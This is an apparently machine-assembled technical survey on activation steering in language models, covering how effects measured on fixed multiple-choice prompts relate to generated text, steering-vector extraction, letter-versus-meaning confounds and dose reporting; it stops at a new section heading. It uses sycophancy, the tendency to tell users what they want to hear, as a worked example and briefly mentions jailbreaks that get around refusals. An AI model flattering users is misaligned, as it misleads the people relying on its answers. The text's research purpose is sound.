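# Whether intervention effects measured on fixed prompts carry over to the text a language model generates

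## The effect on a fixed prompt and the effect on generated text

A language model is a neural network that computes, given any text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. To learn how such a network works, researchers often change something inside it and record how the output changes. Such a change is usually called an intervention. It can act on the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, or on the weights, which are the numbers set during training that stay the same from one text to the next.

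A readout is the quantity researchers use to measure an intervention's effect. Many papers use a narrow one, such as the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers to a fixed prompt. People who use language models mostly care about the text the model writes when it isn't limited to preset answers, and an effect on the narrow readout may not show up there. Whether it does can depend on the strength of the intervention and the exact version of the model.

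### From a prompt to a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a higher logit makes that token a likelier continuation. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, write the probability of token $v$ at step $t$ as

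$$P_t(v) = \frac{\exp(z_t(v))}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_t(u))}$$

where $z_t(v)$ is the logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program that runs the model then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the one with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the prompt and the computation starts again. This loop is autoregressive generation: each token the model produces becomes input for the next.

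Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute logits from a prompt through a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. In the models discussed below, the vector has a few thousand entries. The logits are computed from its final state, so a change made halfway up the stack can affect the output, but only after the later layers have processed it.

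### Three ways to intervene

The commonest intervention adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the residual stream in order to push the model towards some behaviour. With $h$ for the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, $v$ for the steering vector and $a$ for the dose, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h + a\,v$$

The dose is the strength of the intervention, stated as the coefficient $a$ or as the size of the added vector relative to the model's normal activations. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *RealControlBench* that most steering methods amount to adding one scaled vector, and differ in where the vector comes from and where it is added. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares two of these methods. Activation addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt and adds the result at a single token position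 during generation. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the difference in activations over many pairs of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and adds the resulting vector at every token position during generation.

Activation patching takes its material from another run of the same model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which credits the method to Vig and colleagues (2020), uses three runs. In the clean run the model processes an English text followed by a trigger sequence that makes French the likeliest continuation, and the experimenter stores the activations. In the corrupted run noise replaces the trigger, and the model falls back to English. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that at one chosen component the experimenter puts in the stored clean activation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified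 Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual score, which is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch brings back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If a behaviour score $m$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is 3/6, or one half. Asiaee limits recovery to between 0 and 1, which keeps the statistics simple but hides cases where a patch overshoots the clean behaviour or pushes the model the opposite way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that both can happen.

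The remaining family of interventions edits the weights. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, while a targeted edit changes a few matrices, for example to make the model give a new answer to one factual question. An edited weight acts on every prompt and every token until someone restores the old value, whereas a steering vector acts only while the experimenter is adding it. This persistence does not guarantee that the edit's effect is general. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that model edits revert on paraphrases, which means that the old answer can return when the question is reworded.

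A model revision is one exact set of weights, such as a checkpoint, a dated snapshot or a fine-tuned version, so a weight edit technically creates a new revision. To separate the edit from the model it is applied to, we use $\theta$ below for the weights before any edit. We treat the edit as the intervention and the size of the weight change as its dose.

### The two effects in symbols

For a question with one target answer and one alternative, the answer margin $m$ is the model's score for the target minus its score for the alternative. When each answer is a single token, such as the letter A or B, the score can be the token's logit, as in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). Log probabilities give the same margin, because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels in the subtraction.

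Longer answers need teacher forcing. The experimenter supplies a reference answer and reads off the log probability of each of its tokens, with the correct earlier tokens already in place. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, average these over the $K$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$ of an answer,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log P(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

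and subtract the alternative's average from the target's. Nothing the model would have written by itself enters this score.

The fixed-prompt effect is the change in such a readout at a set position in text that the experimenter supplies. For margins, averaged over prompts $x$, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}}(a,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,m(x; a, \theta) - m(x; 0, \theta)\,\big]$$

The generative effect is the change in a property of whole responses that the model writes itself. Let $g(y)$ be a score for a complete response $y$. It might be a word count, or a rating from a judge, which here means a language model that rates generated responses against a written rubric. Then

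$$\Delta_{\text{gen}}(a,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x;\, a,\, \theta)}\big[g(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x;\, 0,\, \theta)}\big[g(y)\big]$$

where $y \sim p(\cdot \mid x; a, \theta)$ means that the response comes from revision $\theta$, on prompt $x$, under dose $a$.

With single-token answers, measuring $\Delta_{\text{fixed}}$ takes one forward pass per prompt and dose, and the text is the same with and without the intervention. Measuring $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ takes a pass for every token of every response. Once the two versions of the model generate different tokens, they are continuing different texts. A later section describes how these differences spread. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) concludes that steering for practical use has to hold over a full response, whereas a multiple-choice test checks one answer token. The two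 effects are also measured in different units, for example logits and rating points, so they should at least point in the same direction.

### A large shift that changes nothing, and a small one that changes everything

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test question offers two answers, (A), which agrees with the user, and (B), which does not. A's logit minus B's is −5 without steering and −3 with it. The fixed-prompt effect is therefore 2 logits, which multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^2$, or about 7.4. But B still has the higher logit, so under greedy decoding the model answers B in both cases. If a hundred test questions all look like this one, the researcher can report a mean shift of 2 logits even though none of the greedy answers changed. With sampling, steering would produce about four more agreeing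 answers in a hundred.

The same model then gets an open request, in which a user pastes in a short story and asks for an opinion. The response can open with "Lovely" or "Honestly", and the two are almost tied, with a margin of −0.1 for "Lovely". Steering raises that margin to +0.1, a shift one tenth the size of the one in the previous example. Greedy decoding now opens with "Lovely" and continues with praise. A judge who gave the candid review 1 out of 5 for sycophancy gives the new one a 5.

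| Invented case | Margin before | Margin after | Shift | Greedy choice | Chance of the target token when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter "A" | −5.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | stays "B" | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| Opening word "Lovely" | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | switches to "Lovely" | 47.5% → 52.5% |

The last column accounts for only the two tokens in question. If $p$ is the target's probability, a small shift in the margin changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ per logit, which is 25 percentage points per logit at a tie and about 0.7 at a margin of −5. Readers can therefore infer very little about behaviour from a shift reported without its baseline. The effect also depends on the decoding rule. Under sampling, the second case moves only 5 responses in 100 from candid to flattering, which raises the mean rating by 0.2 rather than 4.

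There is some evidence that one early token settles the rest of a response to a lettered question. Tan and colleagues, relying on earlier work by Rimsky and colleagues on CAA, report that when a response begins with A or B, the remainder is typically consistent with that option. They take this as evidence that the model makes its choice at the letter. The finding may not extend to free prose, where no single token expresses the choice so plainly.

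### What a causal result depends on

Both formulas require the experimenter to fix the model revision, the prompts, the site of the intervention, the dose and the readout. A measured effect is defined for that combination of conditions.

The model revision matters because a steering vector is computed from the activations of one set of weights, and training fitted the later layers to those particular earlier layers. With other weights, the same vector may have a different effect. The prompts matter because $\Delta_{\text{fixed}}$ is an average over them. In several of the 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, so a different mix of questions from the same dataset could have given a different mean.

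The site of an intervention is the layer and token positions where it acts. Tan and colleagues tried every layer before settling on layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and they added the vector only at the last token position. Their doses ran from −1.5 to 1.5, and results in that range don't show what a dose of 4 would do. Asiaee makes the general point with an intervention that swaps each of a set of internal coordinates, with probability $p$, for its value from another run. A score at $p = 0.1$ supports a claim only about mild swaps, because $p = 0.5$ gives a much harsher family of interventions, even with the same code and metric.

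The margin between answer letters, the likelihood of a teacher-forced sentence and a judge's rating of generated text are separate outcomes, and the rating also depends on the decoding rule. Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same published steering vectors can lead to different conclusions.

### Causal, and still local

Under these five conditions the evidence can be very good, and in one respect better than in medicine. Drug trials have to compare groups because no patient can be observed at the same moment both with and without the drug. With a network, the experimenter can run the same prompt through the same weights twice and change only the intervention. Asiaee notes that there is no extra randomness inside the network, so the prompt and intervention fully determine the activations and the output. Any difference in margin must therefore come from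 the intervention. Estimating $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ takes many responses because sampling reintroduces chance.

This establishes that adding the steering vector caused the change, but not that its direction mattered. A large enough vector in any direction might weaken the model's preferences and raise a margin of −5 towards zero. A norm-matched random control tests for this by adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Gao and colleagues average the effects of five such random vectors and subtract the result from the steering vector's effect. If random vectors had raised the margin in the invented example by 1.5 logits, only 0.5 of the 2-logit increase would be due to the steering vector's direction.

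A result that passes these checks is causal. Whether it holds anywhere else is a matter of external validity, a term from the methodology of experiments. Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2015), quote the classic formulation by Campbell and Stanley (1963), who ask to which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables an effect generalises. The five conditions fit under these headings well enough. Prompts play the part of the population, the revision is the setting, site and dose describe the treatment, and the readout is the measurement. (One could as well treat the revision as the patient. Nothing hangs on it.)

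*Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) gives an example from medicine, in which a drug lowers blood pressure in patients in Germany. The inference that it will do the same in Mexico concerns external validity, and so does the inference that a larger dose will lower blood pressure further in the same German patients. Good design within the experiment does not establish either one. Athey and Imbens, in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), write that even a randomised experiment cannot guarantee external validity, and they attribute most of the problem to treatment effects that vary from case to case. Tan and colleagues' half-and-half datasets clearly show such variation.

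Moving from a fixed prompt to generated text usually changes several conditions at once. The readout changes from a margin to a property of a response, and the prompts change from lettered questions to open requests. The intervention site often changes too, because a vector that was applied at one position is now applied at every token the model produces. If the two effects differ, the researcher can't tell from that difference alone which change is responsible.

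Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for refusal, where a model declines a request. If manipulating activations changes refusal rates in an experiment, this supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Still, one of the common patterns was generalising findings beyond the single set of prompts tested.

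### Why the field measured on multiple choice

Researchers knew early on that the letter test was a stand-in for open-ended generation. Tan and colleagues write in an appendix that open-ended generation is the setting of ultimate interest, but that steering is hard to measure objectively there. Multiple choice avoids this difficulty because the right and wrong answers are unambiguous. In prompts of this format, the two highest logits consistently belonged to the two option letters, so a researcher loses little by ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

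The fixed-prompt measurement also took little compute and no judge. Most of the 40 datasets came from a collection of model-written questions with 1,000 per category, half of which served as test items. With seven doses, that makes about 140,000 margins per model before any variation of the prompts, each from a single pass. The open-ended test by Gao and colleagues covered 918 responses and needed three judge models to score them and human annotators to check a subset of 180.

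The other reason was that early work by Rimsky and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues had found, in Tan and colleagues' summary, that multiple-choice scores generally correlated with open-ended behaviour. This made the shortcut reasonable, but a general correlation may not hold for every behaviour, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) has since reported that steerability on multiple choice does not extend uniformly to open-ended generation. Tan and colleagues listed the multiple-choice format among the limitations of their study.

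## Measuring the effect on fixed prompts

Most of the work in a fixed-prompt test of a steering vector comes before the experimenter compares margins. The experimenter first has to extract the vector from examples, and the vector captures any consistent difference between those examples, intended or not.

### From contrast pairs to a vector

CAA starts from pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example from a dataset on myopic reward, which means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. One text ends with "Answer: (B", the myopic choice, and its partner ends with "Answer: (A". The model processes both, and the experimenter stores the residual stream at the answer letter in one chosen layer.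 With $h(x_i, y_i^+)$ for the activation when the answer shows the behaviour and $h(x_i, y_i^-)$ for the activation when it doesn't, the steering vector is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

The two texts differ in the letter as well as in the choice it stands for. If (B) were the myopic option in every question, the average would reflect both taking the money now and the token B. Tan and colleagues therefore randomise which letter stands for the behaviour. Half the pairs then contribute B minus A and the other half A minus B, so the letter differences should roughly cancel in the average.

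The pairs can also differ in the text before the answer instead of the answer itself. Gao and colleagues use NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. One text describes the chef and the other the engineer, and both end with the same question and three lettered options. The stored activation comes from the last token before the answer. The model is about to answer at that point, so the difference between the two activations can partly reflect which letter it is about to produce, even though neither text contains an answer.

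The average is stable only with enough pairs. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of a set of 500 pairs and compared each with the vector from all 500, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most of the 36 datasets, 150 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95. This method slightly overstates how well small samples do, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even a stable vector can represent a mixture of the behaviour and something else.

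### Splitting the data and scoring the margin

The test questions must not be among those used to produce the vector. Tan and colleagues use 40% of each dataset for extraction, 10% for choosing settings and 50% for the test. Keeping the parts separate takes more care when the items come in families. NormBank has many rows about the same behaviour in the same setting that differ only in a detail such as the person's role, so a random split would put near-copies on both sides. Gao and colleagues assign each whole family to one part. Their test part has 9,353 pairs from 1,302 families, and shares no pair, family or single description with the training part. They also tried a looser split that separated only the pairs. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the results from the two splits matched in the sign of the effect and in whether the confidence interval excluded zero. Leakage therefore mattered little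 in this case, but the strict split was needed to establish that.

Experimenters also have to fix the layer and the dose before the test. If they try thirty layers on the test questions and report the best one, the reported effect is partly luck. Tan and colleagues chose their layers on the 10% set aside for this purpose. Gao and colleagues used the layer nearest three quarters of the way up each of four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and a coefficient of 0.8 throughout their main experiment, without searching for the best settings.

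Each held-out question stops just before the answer, and the effect on it is the change in its margin from the unsteered run to the steered run. Margins for questions from the same family tend to change together, so Gao and colleagues compute confidence intervals by resampling whole families rather than single pairs. In their main analyses, this made the intervals 9% to 30% wider on average. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions, not uncertainty about whether the results would hold in a fifth model.

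### Subtracting a random push

Norm-matched random controls show how much of the effect comes from the vector's direction. They are easy to make: draw every entry from a normal distribution, then rescale the result to the length of $v$. With $z_k$ for the $k$-th draw and $K$ draws in all,

$$r_k = \lVert v\rVert\,\frac{z_k}{\lVert z_k\rVert}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{adj}} = \Delta_{\text{fixed}}(v) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_{\text{fixed}}(r_k)$$

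Gao and colleagues use the same five random vectors for every question, wording and answer format. Some formats may be easier to disturb than others, and drawing new vectors for each format would add noise to the comparison.

On NormBank, the adjusted effect was 4.63 in log probability, which multiplies the odds of the target answer against the alternative by about a hundred. This is a clean effect by the usual standards, because the vector came from separate data, the settings were fixed in advance, and random vectors could not account for the result.

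### The letter and its meaning

During extraction, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Suppose the experimenter steers from taboo towards expected and the margin of C over A goes up. The vector may have made the model judge behaviour more favourably, or just more inclined to write "C" regardless of what the letter stands for. As long as C means expected, the experimenter can't tell from the margin which of these happened.

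Gao and colleagues separate an effect on the judgement (the meaning effect) from an effect on the letter (the letter effect) by keeping the vector, layer and dose fixed and relettering the answers to the same held-out questions. A now means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal". The meaning effect should raise A relative to B. The letter effect should still raise C relative to A, although that now favours "normal" over "expected". The same pair of runs shows both changes.

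| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (as at extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

These are averages over the four models and three steering directions (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected). The letter effect stays at 3.00 or more under every relettering, while the meaning effect ranges from −0.97 to 2.18. In the second and third rows, where no label keeps its old letter, steering moves the model slightly away from the intended judgement.

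Some effect on meaning may still be hidden in those two rows. If a vector acted only on letters and left the third letter's score halfway between the other two, the measured meaning effect would be minus half the letter effect, or about −1.5. The actual values are less negative. But the halfway assumption is a guess, and even if it holds, the letter effect is much larger than the effect on meaning.

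Relettering leaves one ambiguity. C is always in the third row of the list, so an apparent preference for C could be a preference for the last option. Gao and colleagues therefore also vary the order of the rows and replace A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. Their worked example again steers from taboo towards expected, with these options on the screen:

| Row | Identifier | Place in its alphabet | Meaning |
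|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | third, like C | normal |
| 2 | X | first, like A | expected |
| 3 | Y | second, like B | taboo |

If $s$ is the log probability of an identifier, the meaning margin is $s(X) - s(Y)$. The letter margin is $s(Z) - s(X)$, because Z has replaced C and X has replaced A. The row margin is $s(Y) - s(Z)$, because Y is now in the third row and Z in the first. If steering raises $s(Z)$ by 2, lowers $s(X)$ by 1 and leaves $s(Y)$ unchanged, the letter margin rises by 3, the meaning margin falls by 1 and the row margin falls by 2. In this arrangement the three margins always add up to zero, so steering can't increase all of them at once.

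Six letterings, three alphabets and six row orders make 108 conditions. The averages below are raw changes, without the random control subtracted. They exclude combinations of model, lettering and alphabet in which the unsteered model failed a simple check that it interpreted the answer key correctly.

| Model | Meaning effect | Letter effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
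| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The letter effect is larger than the row effect in all four models, and larger than the meaning effect in all but Qwen, where the meaning effect is the largest. The letter effect depends on which characters are used. In Mistral it falls from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, so much of the effect is specific to the tokens present at extraction, and "third in its alphabet" describes only part of what the vector does.

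Without steering, the models classify only 47% to 51% of the NormBank items correctly, where guessing would give 33%. This low accuracy might explain the result, since a vector can hardly shift a judgement that the model isn't making. Gao and colleagues checked this by keeping only the 309 pairs that a model solved under all six letterings. The letter effect on those pairs was 1.46 and exceeded the meaning effect by 0.43, close to the figures for looser selections.

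### Where the letter effect sits in the vector

A steering vector with thousands of entries can contain several components. To find the one responsible for the letters, Gao and colleagues compute the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits for each training prompt. This gradient is the direction in the residual stream that most quickly raises one letter's logit relative to the other's. They then use a standard matrix decomposition to summarise the gradients in a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model. Finally, they split the steering vector into the part inside this subspace and the part at right angles to it, and add each part separately.

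The part inside has only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retains 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder has 84.6% of the squared length and retains 1.0% of the effect. The effect percentages use a different scale, the gap between option probabilities, on which the full vector's letter effect is 0.215. The remainder also has almost no meaning effect, about 0.006 on the same scale, so removing the letter component doesn't leave a vector that steers the judgement.

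This also shows a weakness of ordinary random controls. On average, a random vector in $d$ dimensions has a fraction $r/d$ of its squared length in any given $r$-dimensional subspace. For 16 dimensions out of 4,000 that is 0.4%, compared with 15.4% for the steering vector. The random controls therefore barely change the part of the residual stream that sets the letters, so subtracting their effect can't reveal that the steering vector changes it. As a harder control, Gao and colleagues drew random vectors inside the subspace, with the same length as the steering vector's component there. These disturbed the distribution over the options almost as much as that component did, but their letter effect was only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the component. The letter effect therefore depends on the component's exact direction within the subspace, as well as its presence there.

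The letter effect also depends on the depth in the model and on where in the prompt the vector is extracted. With all vectors scaled to a common length, the meaning effect was slightly larger than the letter effect halfway up the models, but the letter effect was larger at three quarters of the depth and above. Extracting the vector at the end of the description, before the question and the options, reduced the letter effect by 98.3%. The meaning effect was small at both extraction points, so extracting earlier did not produce a vector that worked.

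### Tasks and models where meaning wins

The same audit gave different results on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the four models, the letter effect again exceeded the meaning effect under all five reletterings, but Qwen showed a larger meaning effect under every one. Qwen was also the most accurate model under most letterings, which suggests that the vector can act on a model's judgement when the model does the task well. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma was right about two thirds of the time and still had the largest gap in favour of the letter effect.

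On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect under all five reletterings. This doesn't establish that moral judgements about actions are easier to steer than norms about situations, because the Social Chemistry and NormBank experiments also differed in layer, dose and the pairing of examples. The Social Chemistry vectors came from earlier layers in three of the four models, and letter effects tend to be weaker at earlier layers on NormBank too. Researchers therefore have to test for a letter effect in each new combination of model, task and layer, even if another study found none.

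Gao and colleagues also improved the extraction itself by building a second vector, averaged over extractions under all six letterings. This is similar to Tan and colleagues' use of randomised letters. With the new vector, the meaning effect exceeded the letter effect in Llama and Gemma, while the letter effect remained slightly larger in Mistral. The gain under the original lettering dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have rejected the new vector. But it did better than the old one when the model had to give the label as a word, with a gain of 3.91 against 2.85.

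The balanced vector was tested on the same six letterings used to build it, so the test was easy. The vectors published by Rimsky and colleagues, who introduced CAA, provide some independent support. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters A and B in the test questions, the vectors for hallucination and refusal had 94% to 110% of their original effect. The large letter effects on NormBank came from vectors extracted under one fixed lettering, so they may overstate the problem for studies that randomised the letters.

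An effect can also miss its target in ways that relettering won't detect. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) located a small set of weights that support factual sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's false belief, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and the model's other capabilities stayed largely intact, but the model also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The edit had weakened a general tendency to revise answers in response to new information, yet it would have looked like a success on a test with only prompts from mistaken users. The more that milder measures, including steering, reduced agreement with the user, the more they also reduced agreement with reliable sources (a correlation of 0.90 in open-weight models). A second set of prompts can reveal this problem if the intended effect and the suspected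 side effect would lead to different answers on them.

### Items that move the wrong way

Everything so far has concerned averages over items. Tan and colleagues were the first to look systematically at the individual items behind them. Their measure, steerability, is the slope of a straight line through the margins at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. Because these doses are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the least-squares slope reduces to

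$$S = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{a} a\, m(a)$$

where $m(a)$ is the margin at dose $a$. The unit is logits per unit of dose. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. Calculated item by item, steerability varied widely within every dataset. In some, such as the one on myopic reward, the items formed two clusters far from the median, and in some datasets one of the clusters was on the negative side. The average then describes hardly any actual item.

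The answer format is again part of the explanation. The vectors worked better on some letters than on others, even though the letters were balanced during extraction. Steering was stronger towards B in a dataset on corrigibility (the willingness to accept changes to one's goals) and towards A in a dataset on self-awareness. When the answers were Yes and No, steering towards Yes was generally easier.

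A vector that favours one answer letter can move some items the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the target answer's margin by 1 logit through the meaning and also favours B over A by 2 logits. Items with B as the target answer gain 3 logits, and items with A as the target lose 1. If the test has equal numbers of each, the mean change is +1, which equals the meaning effect, even though half of the items moved the wrong way. These reversals are visible only if the researcher also reports the two halves separately. In some real datasets, the letter and the Yes/No format explained a large part of the variation, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

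Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted the items that moved the wrong way in 36 of these datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and a single dose of 1. About a third of all items did, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to move roughly half the items each way, so by this measure the vectors for the worst datasets did about as well as an unrelated one. The count treats a change of −0.01 the same as a change of −3, so it is best reported with the full distribution.

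Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the contrast pairs, which differed in whether they included an explicit instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. Every version raised the margin on average, and none was clearly best. But each version still moved the margin the wrong way on 29% to 43% of items. Even in the six datasets that responded best, where the mean effect was 2.1 to 3.2 logits, that share was 9.5% to 22.5%, depending on the version.

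The seven versions produced different vectors, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They mostly succeeded on the same datasets, but Braun reports that agreement on single items was much weaker, and negative for some pairs of versions. An item that one vector pushes the wrong way may respond correctly to another vector for the same behaviour.

The effect of steering also depends on the text around an item. Tan and colleagues inserted instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied vectors extracted under one set of instructions to questions with a different set. Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both settings, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effect was usually smaller in the new setting. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a problem for anyone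 who wants to use steering to make a model do something it normally wouldn't.

### Predicting a poor vector from its training pairs

Each contrast pair contributes one difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If the differences point in many directions, the average represents none of them well. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Datasets with high similarity had larger effects and fewer items that shifted in the wrong direction, so researchers can partly predict these results before running any test.

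A second predictor looks at the two groups of activations, those with the behaviour and those without it, along the line through their means. The discriminability index is the distance between the means divided by the typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is 1, and many activations without the behaviour lie further along the line than many with it. Adding the steering vector moves every activation by the same amount. Steering was more reliable on datasets with a high $d'$.

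Braun interprets these results as a sign that some behaviours have no single direction in the model, so no fixed vector can capture them. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two-option questions. Braun also found that other directions could separate the two groups even in datasets where steering worked badly. This finding is weak evidence because the test used 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and with fewer points than dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate two groups, however they are labelled. The two predictors are more useful as a warning. They need only the activations already collected for extraction, and a low value is a good reason to expect many wrong-way items. A high value is weaker evidence of success, since contrast pairs with a fixed lettering could all give nearly the same direction even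 if it mostly encodes the letter.

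## Choosing and reporting the dose

Gao and colleagues steered with a coefficient of 0.8, and Braun and colleagues with a coefficient of 1. We can't tell from the coefficients alone which intervention was stronger. Each coefficient multiplies a vector whose length depends on the examples, the layer and the model. The strength of the intervention also depends on the length of the residual stream vector it is added to.

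### The relative dose

Suppose a steering vector has length 4 and the coefficient is 2, so the added vector has length 8. At a layer where the residual stream typically has length 80, the addition is one tenth of that length. Where the typical length is only 20, the same vector and coefficient give 0.4. The relative dose is this ratio:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert a\,v\rVert}{r}, \qquad r = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert$$

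Here $r$ is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the chosen layer. The ratio matters because later layers normalise the residual stream before processing it, which removes most of the information about its length but keeps its direction. If the added vector is at right angles to the residual stream, a relative dose of 0.1 turns the stream by about 6 degrees, 0.4 by about 22 degrees and 1 by 45 degrees.

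Activation lengths differ as much in real models as in the invented layers. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, measured an average length of 28.5 at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B and 126 at layer 3 of Gemma-2-9B. A vector of length 10 would be a relative dose of 0.35 in Qwen and 0.08 in Gemma. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), residual stream activations are also longer in larger models, so a vector of fixed length is relatively weaker there.

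Using one average per layer is reasonable if the residual lengths at that layer are similar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) checked this on 5,918 question-and-answer texts. From the fourth layer onwards, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 8.5% of their mean in the four main models and at most 14.6% in all eight. Gemma models may be an exception, since *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much larger variation at most of their layers. Scaling the push to each token's residual length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does, avoids the problem. The relative dose is then the same at every token, but the length of the added vector varies.

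A relative dose of 1 is a very strong push. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that handles both images and text, reports that the residual stream at three layers had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had lengths of 33 to 59. A relative dose of 1 is therefore about seven times the size of these natural differences, and a push that matches them is a relative dose of about 0.14. (A later section covers what happens inside the model at doses far above natural changes.) With CAA, a coefficient of 1 on the unscaled vector adds one average difference between the paired examples. This is also a useful unit if the researcher reports the vector's length.

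Using the same relative dose makes two experiments comparable in strength but doesn't guarantee equal effects, so researchers still have to measure the effect in each one. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured the change in another, always at a relative dose of 0.2. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales its coefficients by residual length, so the same coefficient should give about the same relative dose at every layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the residual length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, near the output. The same coefficients therefore produced a push about 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and the text lost coherence there.

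### A theory of steering strength

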